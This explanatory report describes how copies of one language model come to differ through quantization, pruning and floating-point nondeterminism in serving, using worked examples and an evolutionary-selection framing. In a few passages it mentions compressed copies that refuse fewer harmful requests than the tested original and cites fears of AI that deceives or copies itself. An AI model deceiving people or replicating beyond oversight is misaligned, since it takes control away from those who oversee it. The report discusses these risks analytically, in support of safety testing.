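# Unintended differences between copies of one AI model: quantization, inference nondeterminism and numerical error

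## What counts as a copy and what selection would need

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs as many copies. The company that trained it runs it on many machines at once, other companies may offer it from their own data centres, and if the developer publishes the files, anyone can download and run them. These copies differ a little, and sometimes more than a little, without anyone intending it. This can happen because someone shrank the file to fit on a cheaper chip, because two data centres run different software, or because a chip added the same numbers in a different order. Users mostly assume that all the copies behave alike. Safety testers often assume this too when they test one copy, or a few, and apply the result to the rest.

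One worry is that the copy in use behaves worse than the copy that passed the tests. A more speculative worry, drawn from evolutionary biology, is that if copies differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different speeds, the population of copies could shift in a direction nobody chose. Judging either worry requires knowing roughly how a model turns stored numbers into text.

### Weights, tokens and logits

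A model is a program together with a list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Large models have billions of weights. A checkpoint is a file that stores them. Once training ends, ordinary use reads the weights but does not change them.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens. A customer-service model has read "refund order please" and represents that text internally as the pair of numbers (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has weights (2.0, 1.0), so its logit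 is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other tokens' logits, calculated the same way with their own weights, are 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request.

To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. That gives 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The last step, decoding, picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so here the model always looks up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in about 36 runs out of 100 the model does something else. Sampling is still repeatable in principle, because the computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure that yields the same draws from the same starting number, or seed. The chosen token then joins the text and the model computes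 again with it included, so one different token early in an answer can change all the rest.

Sampling adds randomness deliberately, while unintended differences arise earlier, in the logits. Suppose rounding changes the 2.0 in the toy example to 1.9. The logit for looking up the order falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and its probability from 63.7% to 61.4%, but greedy decoding still picks it. If the runner-up's logit had been 2.45 instead of 1.35, the same rounding would have changed the decision. A changed decision of this kind is called a flip. Under greedy decoding, a small numerical difference changes the decision only when the top options are nearly tied.

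### Exact copying, and how to check it

A checkpoint is a file, and computers copy files exactly, so an ordinary download adds no variation unless a fault occurs. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a philosophical paper about possible future minds in software, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) count the ease and speed of exact reproduction among the most basic features of software.

Users can check a downloaded model with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from the whole file. According to a 2015 standard from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the input will very probably change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs with the same hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how publishers can use hashes to sign a release. The publisher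 lists the hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The publisher then digitally signs the whole list, and the check fails if even one bit of one weight has changed.

A hash comparison shows only whether two files are identical. It doesn't measure how much they differ, since a single flipped bit fails the check in the same way as a completely different model. Two parties whose hashes match hold the same weights, but they may still get different answers, because the answers also depend on the software, the chip and the settings.

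Here, "copy" means any running or stored instance that derives from one released model without further training meant to change its behaviour. This includes compressed versions and programs answering requests on a server, as well as bit-identical downloads. A fine-tuned version doesn't count, because somebody has trained it on new examples to make it behave differently.

### Where unintended differences enter

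| Source | What it alters | Does the difference last? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization: storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, so that each one lands on a coarser grid | The weights, if the stored file holds the rounded numbers; the computation, if the serving program rounds as it runs | Yes, as long as anyone uses that file or that setting |
| Pruning: setting some weights to zero, or removing parts of the model | The weights | Yes |
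| Serving software and hardware: the program that loads the weights and answers requests, and the chips under it | Settings (defaults, the way the program assembles the prompt) and computation (number formats, numerical routines) | Until somebody updates or replaces the system, which may bring in a new difference |
| Rounding order: a chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits | The computation | Usually not, where the order shifts from run to run, for instance with the other requests in the same batch; a fixed order gives a fixed result |
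| Hardware faults: a flipped bit in memory, a defective chip | The weights held in memory, or the computation | Until the program reloads the weights or somebody replaces the part; longer if the damage reaches a stored file |

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish serving and rounding effects from sampling because these effects can shift the probabilities before the decoder picks a token. Customers of a hosted service usually can't remove them by fixing the seed. The tutorial also covers external sources of variation, such as a changed web page or a new database record. These make an AI agent act differently by changing its input, so the different behavior isn't evidence that the copy itself has changed.

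The last column of the table matters because a lasting difference stays with a copy from run to run. If a compressed copy refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, it will keep doing so for everyone who runs it under the same conditions. Run-to-run noise changes each time the same copy runs, so it makes behaviour less predictable but doesn't make one copy consistently different from the others. Hardware faults can cause either kind of difference.

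A difference can also last without passing to further copies. A server may keep an unusual default setting for months, but copying the model's weights from that server does not copy the setting.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. These variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three principles hold, the population will evolve by natural selection.

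Lewontin stresses that the principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, such as genes, and that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. The principles also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

Lewontin's paper also gives a numerical example with two variants, from experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that an enzyme copied in a test tube. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. If one molecule in a thousand is the mutant at the start, then after 41 minutes the original type has doubled ten times and the mutant about twenty and a half times, which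 makes the mutant about 59% of the mixture, provided the raw materials hold out. Without the chemical, both types double every minute and the mutant stays at one in a thousand, so whether the difference between the molecules affects their shares of the mixture depends on their surroundings.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found a flaw in Lewontin's first wording of the third principle, which required fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects anyone's success. Only the trait needs to be heritable, and Lewontin's later wording requires no more than that. Godfrey-Smith also points out that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. He adds that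 the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. This matters for software, where a person usually does the selecting by deciding which file to download.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and volunteers post two compressed versions, one with 8 bits per weight and one with 4. The 4-bit file runs on an ordinary laptop, so it is downloaded three times as often. The files differ, each download matches its source file bit for bit, and one version spreads faster. Under the corrected conditions, this is enough for the mix of copies to change. In this example, the 4-bit version spreads faster only because it is smaller, and any changes the coarser rounding made to the model's behaviour spread with it.

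Unlike copying the RNA in the test tube, copying a checkpoint produces no variants, so the supply of variants depends on people compressing files, changing the serving software, or failing to notice a fault.

### One round of sorting, or many

The mix of copies can change without the kind of evolution that worries people. *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (Vrba and Gould, 1986) distinguishes sorting from selection, which biologists often conflate. Sorting means that some variants die sooner or multiply more than others. Selection is one possible cause of sorting, and chance is another. If the 4-bit file leads because it appeared first in a list of search results, sorting has occurred even though the file itself has no advantage.

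Godfrey-Smith gives an example of culling in which disease kills one of two types in a population faster than the other, and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he is inclined to call this only part of evolution by natural selection. An engineer who tries five compressed versions of a model and deletes four is doing much the same kind of culling.

Cumulative evolution needs new variation to arise on top of what the last round of selection kept. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) shows how much difference this makes with a combination lock, an example that goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each, and only one 23-letter phrase opens it. Opening it by spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take around 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes.

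With a billion random trials, one can expect to hit a target about 6 letters long, and with a billion searchers making a billion trials each, about 12. A popular model may have an enormous number of copies in use, but by this reckoning a single round of selection among them is a weak way to arrive at anything complicated. Repeatedly filtering the same fixed set doesn't help either. Arthur compares that to pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves, where the finest sieve alone would have given the same result.

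Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection are looser than Lewontin's in one respect, since they require neither a population nor reproduction. Features must vary over time, some states must persist longer than others, and the variation must stay below an error threshold, above which the process loses old gains too fast to build on them. Run-to-run noise fails the last condition because none of its effects carry over to the next run unless something records them.

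A single round of sorting can still do harm. It cannot produce behaviour that no existing copy has, but a somewhat lower refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines) doesn't take many steps to develop. If a popular compressed file already has a lower rate, one round is enough to put that file on a great many machines.

How far today's AI systems meet these conditions is disputed. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is routine in AI but that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern systems. That seems right for exact copies, but compressed files do differ and pass their differences on. Whether those differences accumulate depends on how long the lines of descent get. If everyone makes compressed versions from the original release, each line is one step long and nothing accumulates.

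Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, are much more alarmed about what they call evolvable AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry had objected that they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Their reply rests largely on precaution, and the dangers they fear most involve deception and systems that copy themselves, which have little to do with rounding error. But one of their arguments also applies to someone choosing a compressed model file by its benchmark scores. Even when humans do the choosing, they can judge a complex system only by its behaviour in tests, and tests are poor at catching rare, severe failures.

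Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check five properties before treating an AI deployment as evolvable, including heritable persistence, a mechanism for variation, and selection pressure. They name only deliberate or self-directed mechanisms, such as fine-tuning, merging models and self-modification, and do not list unintended differences between copies. Whether those differences belong on the list depends on the answers to four questions.

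1. Do the copies differ in what they do, and not only in their stored numbers?
2. Does the difference last from one run to the next?
3. Do further copies inherit it?
4. Does it affect which copies spread?

The sources of difference can fail at different questions. Noise from rounding order can pass the first question and fail the second. The server with the odd default setting passes the second but fails the third, unless people copy its configuration along with the weights. A compressed file passes the second and third almost automatically. The remaining questions are how the file behaves and, harder to answer, whether that behaviour affects which file people choose.

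## How quantization and pruning change the weights

Developers mostly publish models with 16 bits per weight, which makes large models expensive to run. OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, needed five 80-gigabyte graphics chips (GPUs) at 16 bits. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) fit it onto one by cutting most of the weights to 3 bits each. The compressed model also generated text about three times as fast, because a chip generating text spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and smaller weights take less time to fetch. People compress models for these savings, and any change in what the model does is a side effect that depends on how the rounding works.

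### Round-to-nearest

The simplest method works through the weights one small group at a time. Here it is with four weights and 4 bits each, using the whole numbers from −7 to 7 as the available levels:

1. Group the weights: 0.70, −0.21, 0.04, −0.56.
2. Set a scale. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is 0.70, and it should land on the top level, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.
3. Divide each weight by the scale, which gives 7, −2.1, 0.4 and −5.6, and round to the nearest whole number: 7, −2, 0, −6.
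4. Store those four small integers, plus the scale once for the whole group.
5. When the model runs, multiply back: 0.70, −0.20, 0.00, −0.60.

Rounding moves each weight in the group by at most half a step, which is 0.05 here. Small weights change most in proportion to their size, and 0.04 has become zero. In a big model the errors roughly even out. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, in which errors spread evenly across one step and their average square is the step squared divided by 12. An extra bit roughly halves the step, so it cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

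The step size depends on the largest weight in the group. If a fifth weight of 7.0 joined the example, the scale would rise to 1.0 and the first four weights would round to 1, 0, 0 and −1. Practical formats therefore use small groups, often of 32 or 128 weights, each with its own scale. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

Repeating the quantization doesn't change the weights any further, as long as each pass uses the same grid. The group is now 0.70, −0.20, 0.00 and −0.60. Its largest weight is still 0.70, so the scale is still 0.1 and the integers are still 7, −2, 0 and −6.

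Rounding a second time on a different grid, however, can add error. Suppose the second person divides the largest weight by 8 instead of 7, so that the step is 0.0875. Rounded straight from the original, −0.56 becomes −0.525. Rounded from the already compressed value of −0.60, it becomes −0.6125, which is further from −0.56. The *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, requantizes only if the user turns that option on. According to the tool's documentation, requantizing can severely reduce quality compared with starting from a 16-bit or 32-bit file.

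### GPTQ and AWQ

Round-to-nearest uses only the weights. Each layer of the model multiplies its inputs, called activations, by its weights and adds up the products. A weight's effect on the output depends on the activations it multiplies, which depend on the text the model is reading. More careful methods therefore first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record the activations.

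GPTQ, the method Frantar and colleagues introduced, uses the recorded inputs to keep each layer's output close to the original. It chooses rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the layer's original weights and X the recorded inputs. It rounds one column of weights at a time, and after each column it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible.

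Suppose that the inputs to the third and fourth of the four weights are always equal in the calibration text. Those two weights then affect the output only through their sum, which is originally −0.52. Rounding the third weight from 0.04 to 0.00 lowers the sum by 0.04, so GPTQ adds 0.04 to the fourth weight, changing it from −0.56 to −0.52, and then rounds it to −0.50. Round-to-nearest would make the fourth weight −0.60, which is closer to its original value, but the sum would then be −0.60. GPTQ's sum of −0.50 is much closer to the original.

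GPTQ can preserve a model's accuracy much better than round-to-nearest quantization. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. The original OPT-175B scored 8.34 on a set of Wikipedia articles. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised that to 10.54, worse than an uncompressed model with a thirteenth as many weights, while GPTQ gave 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest gave about 7,300 and GPTQ gave 8.68. A 3-bit copy of OPT-175B could therefore be nearly intact or useless, depending on how it was quantized. The GPTQ run took about four hours on one GPU and used only 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each, drawn from a collection of web pages, for calibration.

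AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, uses calibration data to identify the most important weights. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that a small share of weights matters far more than the rest. They quantized a 6.7-billion-weight model to 3 bits with round-to-nearest, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Then they kept 1% of the weight channels (the weights that share an input) at 16 bits. Choosing the channels with the largest weights lowered perplexity only to 22.37, while choosing the channels with the largest input activations lowered it to 11.39.

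Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets most of the benefit without mixing them. It multiplies the important weights by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged except for rounding error. Suppose the 0.04 weight from the example is multiplied by large activations. Doubled to 0.08, it rounds to 0.10 because the scale is still 0.1, and halving its input makes it act as a weight of 0.05 instead of 0. In Lin and colleagues' test, quadrupling the weights gave a worse perplexity than doubling them (12.36 against 11.92), because a scaled-up weight can become the largest in its group, which widens the rounding steps for the other weights.

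Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its corrections too closely to the calibration text and do worse on other text. AWQ uses only the average size of the activations in each channel, so it can't fit the calibration text as closely. With both methods, a sample of at most a few hundred thousand tokens partly determines how the compressed model behaves on all other text.

### GGUF files

People who run models on their own laptops mostly meet quantization as a GGUF file, the format llama.cpp reads. One model typically comes in a range of types with names like Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, and the first number is roughly the bits per weight. llama.cpp's own measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, show how rough it is:

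| Type | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (not quantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

The older types, such as Q8_0 and Q4_0, are close to the worked example, with one scale for each block of 32 weights. Q4_0 uses the levels −8 to 7. Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, which helps when the block's weights don't centre on zero. The "K" types divide a super-block of 256 weights into smaller groups and compress the groups' scales as well. A final S, M or L in the name stands for small, medium or large. Most presets also use more bits for some parts of the model than for others, which is one reason a "2-bit" file can average more than 3 bits per weight.

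These choices affect what the model can do. Kurt compressed Llama 3.1 8B with 13 of the types and tested each compressed version on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The 16-bit original got 77.6% right, while the three versions labelled 3-bit got 68.3%, 73.2% and 74.1%.

Llama.cpp can use calibration data too. It can run text through the model to compute an optional importance matrix, which marks the weights that should be rounded most carefully. The documentation highly recommends using one, but two files with the same type label may differ in whether one was used.

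### Low-bit floating point

The methods described so far use evenly spaced levels. A floating-point format spaces them unevenly by splitting the bits between an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and a few leading digits. In the 4-bit version, one bit holds the sign, two hold the exponent and one holds the digits. According to *CertiSum* (2026), the available values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, so they are closer together near zero. Trained weights tend to cluster there, so it makes sense to have more levels in that range.

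Two 4-bit formats dominate. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 weights one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. For the four example weights, the scale is 1/8, the smallest power of two that keeps 0.70 within the format's top level of 6. The weights become 0.75, −0.1875, 0.0625 and −0.50. Here 0.04 stays nonzero, but 0.70, which the integer grid preserved exactly, changes to 0.75. NVFP4, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale that need not be a power of two, plus one more scale for a whole matrix of weights. Because its blocks are smaller, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

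In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVFP4's finer scaling represented unusually large values better than MXFP4's and rounded fewer small ones to zero. This doesn't show which format makes the better copy. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that both are strong candidates with a suitable recipe, though techniques that suit one don't always suit the other.

The 8-bit format, FP8, degrades a model much less than 4-bit formats do. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) treats it as near-lossless, and simple round-to-nearest is often enough.

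### What people use in 2026

Quantized models account for a growing share of open-model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones received 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. These figures include image and speech models as well as language models, and they exclude models that companies quantize privately on their own servers, so they probably understate how much of the text people read comes from quantized models.

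The records don't break the total down by format, but other sources suggest that a fairly small number of formats are in common use. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026), a study of compressed models that write code, identifies 4 bits as the most widely adopted setting. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) names GGUF's K types, AWQ and GPTQ as the mainstream formats for running models locally. Data centres make more use of FP8 and, increasingly, 4-bit floating-point formats. The software company Red Hat (2026) has published NVFP4 versions of popular models, one of them about 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit original.

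Developers themselves publish models in these formats. *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* (2026), an engineer's survey, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 in FP8, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with many of its weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 4-bit integers. A 4-bit release can be the original model, so converting it to a GGUF file may round the weights a second time, on a different grid.

Hardware further limits the choice of format. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X handle MXFP4 directly, but Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* lists NVFP4 only for Blackwell. Someone with a different chip will probably choose another format because of the hardware, not the model's behavior, and will get different rounding errors as a result.

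### The key-value cache

Serving programs can also quantize a model's key-value cache, which leaves the weight file unchanged. The cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. It grows with the length of the text. For OPT-175B it took about 9 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, and conversations with current models can run far longer. Rounding the cache, typically to 8 bits, saves memory. *ReQAT* (2026) discusses setups that go lower, with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits.

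Felicio (2026) points out in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that cache quantization doesn't act on the weights. Like any other server setting, it can stay in place for months, but somebody who copies only the weights doesn't get it. The same is true of rounding activations as the model runs. Even llama.cpp, which mainly compresses weights, rounds activations to 8 bits inside some operations.

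### Quantization-aware training

The methods above are all forms of post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training introduces rounding during training. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, makes predictions with rounded versions, and adjusts the high-precision weights so that the rounded model predicts well. Rounded values change in jumps, which leaves no usable slope to guide these adjustments, so the program uses an approximate one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks this approach highest for quality among the common methods but notes that it is expensive.

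Kimi K2 Thinking was made this way. When the developer does the training and then tests the rounded model, rounding creates no difference between the tested model and the released one. An outsider can also use the method to repair a model after compression. This is further training, but it is meant to restore the old behaviour, so the result still counts as a copy. It is less predictable than a copy that was only rounded, because training can move weights by much more than half a step.

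### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero instead of rounding them to a grid. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Pruning half of the group 0.70, −0.21, 0.04 and −0.56 this way gives 0.70, 0, 0 and −0.56.

Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, which it measures on calibration text. If the second input is usually ten times as large as the others, the scores are 0.70, 2.10, 0.04 and 0.56, so Wanda keeps −0.21 and removes −0.56, the opposite of what magnitude pruning does. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. It resembles GPTQ because both descend from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a technique from the early 1990s that removed weights from small networks and corrected the rest.

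Cruder pruning methods remove whole layers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested layer removal and Wanda alongside quantization and found that answers changed even when overall accuracy held up. As with rounding, applying the same pruning rule again at the same setting tends to change nothing, because the zeros are already the smallest weights.

### Why two people get different files

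The four example weights have now come back in several forms:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.21, 0.04, −0.56 |
| Round-to-nearest, levels −7 to 7 | 0.70, −0.20, 0.00, −0.60 |
| GPTQ, if the third and fourth inputs are always equal | 0.70, −0.20, 0.00, −0.50 |
| AWQ, if it doubles the third weight before rounding | 0.70, −0.20, 0.05, −0.60 |
| MXFP4 | 0.75, −0.1875, 0.0625, −0.50 |
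| Magnitude pruning by half | 0.70, 0, 0, −0.56 |
| Wanda by half, if the second input is ten times as large | 0.70, −0.21, 0, 0 |

Two people who compress the same release with different methods will get different files. Even with the same method, their files can differ if they choose different settings. Bit width and group size change the grid of values that weights are rounded to, as does leaving some parts of the model at higher precision.

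The choice of calibration text also changes the weights, though less obviously. In the GPTQ row, the fourth weight is −0.50 only because two inputs matched in the sample. If they were unrelated in another text, the same program with the same settings would store −0.60. Calibration text does vary in practice. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on web pages, while Felicio used 128 shorter passages from Wikipedia articles and then repeated the work with web text as a check. GGUF users can supply any text they like for an importance matrix, and Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models also describes applying scales from AWQ before making a GGUF file. Two files labeled Q4_K_M can therefore hold different weights.

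The software version can also affect the quantized weights, because developers keep adjusting the rounding procedures. Hugging Face hosts a web page that makes GGUF files without any installation. The page updates to the latest llama.cpp code every six hours, so two people who choose the same settings a month apart may be running different code.

A fixed recipe, though, should give a repeatable result. Round-to-nearest involves no chance, so the same weights, grid and software give the same integers. GPTQ's calibration passages are a random sample, but anyone who keeps the list of passages, or the seed that picked them, can reuse them. Kurt's comparison states its recipe in full, with one input file, one exact version of llama.cpp, and only the name of the type changing from file to file. GPU arithmetic is one likely source of differences. Methods that use calibration data have to run the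 model, and the last digits of GPU results can vary from run to run, so a weight that falls almost exactly between two levels might be rounded either way. Comparing hashes would show whether that had happened.

Compression produces a new variant when somebody chooses a setting that nobody has used on that model before, whereas mutation supplies variants steadily. Most people choose from a list of settings. Llama.cpp's documentation, for example, gives measurements for 23 quantized types. Varying the calibration text could produce a practically endless number of files, but most will never exist, because people tend to keep the defaults or download a file that someone else has made.

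A small number of suppliers make many of those files. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in repackaging models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models, although some of their work is converting models between formats rather than quantizing them. Hugging Face (2026) says that individuals and small groups who quantize and redistribute models have real influence over what ordinary users can run.

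## Why the same weights give different answers from run to run

Even with identical weights and greedy decoding, a model can give different text for the same prompt, including when one person sends it repeatedly to the same server. The main cause is the way computers add numbers.

### Floating-point sums depend on their order

Floating-point numbers keep only a few leading digits, so adding them often means rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, illustrates this with a toy format that keeps three decimal digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits.

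Rounding can erase a number entirely. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small relative to 10²⁰ to change the first sum. Grouping the same numbers as 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

Language models mostly run in low-precision number formats. BF16, a very common format, has 16 bits, of which seven hold the digits. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses ten for the digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 uses 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding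 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

### From a sum to a different sentence

Every logit is the result of a long chain of such sums, so a rounding difference in one of them can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run of a model, greedy decoding chose "know", which had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run on the same question, it chose "have", which had 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

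The probabilities imply that the two logits were about 0.125 apart in the first run and practically equal in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would account for the whole change.

After a flip, the two answers can diverge completely. Longer answers are more likely to contain a flip because they have more tokens. If one token in a thousand flips, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one flip, and a 5,000-token answer has a chance of over 99%.

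### Why the order changes

Until recently, the usual explanation was that GPUs add numbers in an unpredictable order. A GPU has many cores working at once. If each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, an operation called an atomic add, the order depends on which core finishes first, and tiny differences in timing can change it. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had believed much the same, "like many others".

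Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding contributes to the differences but disagrees that timing does. Generating text with a language model rarely involves atomic adds. Programmers can avoid them by, for example, splitting a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and adding the subtotals in a fixed order. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit.

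The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does change from run to run. Software divides up the work partly according to the size of the batch. Each core can do whole sums by itself when there are plenty of requests, but with only a few, this would leave some cores idle. The software may then split each sum between several cores and combine the subtotals, which changes the rounding.

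The lab showed this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669. This was small relative to the numbers involved, since each answer was a sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million. But the other rows should not have affected the answers. The calculation lacks batch invariance, the property that a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests the server processes with it.

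The cache can have a similar effect. In the attention step, the model draws on earlier tokens by summing over them. Suppose the software does this in blocks of 32 tokens. A new text of 128 tokens makes four blocks. If the server has already cached the first 80 tokens and handles them separately, they make three blocks and the other 48 make two, so the sum has five parts. The rounding for a given prompt can therefore depend on whether the server has recently processed one with the same beginning.

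Given the same requests in the same batches, the server would produce the same outputs. But users can't see or control what other people are sending, so the results vary unpredictably for them. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind a widely used serving program, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of this variation.

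To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

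The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which run more slowly, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one model and one prompt. A shorter answer or a prompt with fewer near-ties would presumably have given fewer versions.

### Different GPUs, different scores

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All runs used greedy decoding. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition maths problems), MATH500 (a larger maths set) and three sets of programming problems.

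The largest effects on accuracy were in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models:

| Measure across the 12 set-ups | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24: standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24: standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500: standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
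| MATH500: standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| MATH500: average token position at which answers first differ | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The first BF16 result, which the paper's abstract describes as up to 9% variation in accuracy, is a standard deviation, so it measures typical scatter rather than the full range. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. However, AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points, and the same model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by only about one point.

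The two ordinary chat models varied by less than two points on AIME'24, much less than the reasoning models. Their answers were far shorter, with a limit of 2,048 tokens against 32,768 for the reasoning models, so their runs had fewer chances to diverge.

More precise arithmetic mostly helped. On MATH500, one reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere on 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and only a few per cent in FP32 (the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another). FP16 was a less reliable fix than FP32. The other reasoning model's AIME'24 accuracy varied by 6.0 points in FP16, compared with 4.6 in BF16. Even in FP32, 24% of the first model's answers on the hardest programming set still diverged, though its accuracy varied by less than half a point.

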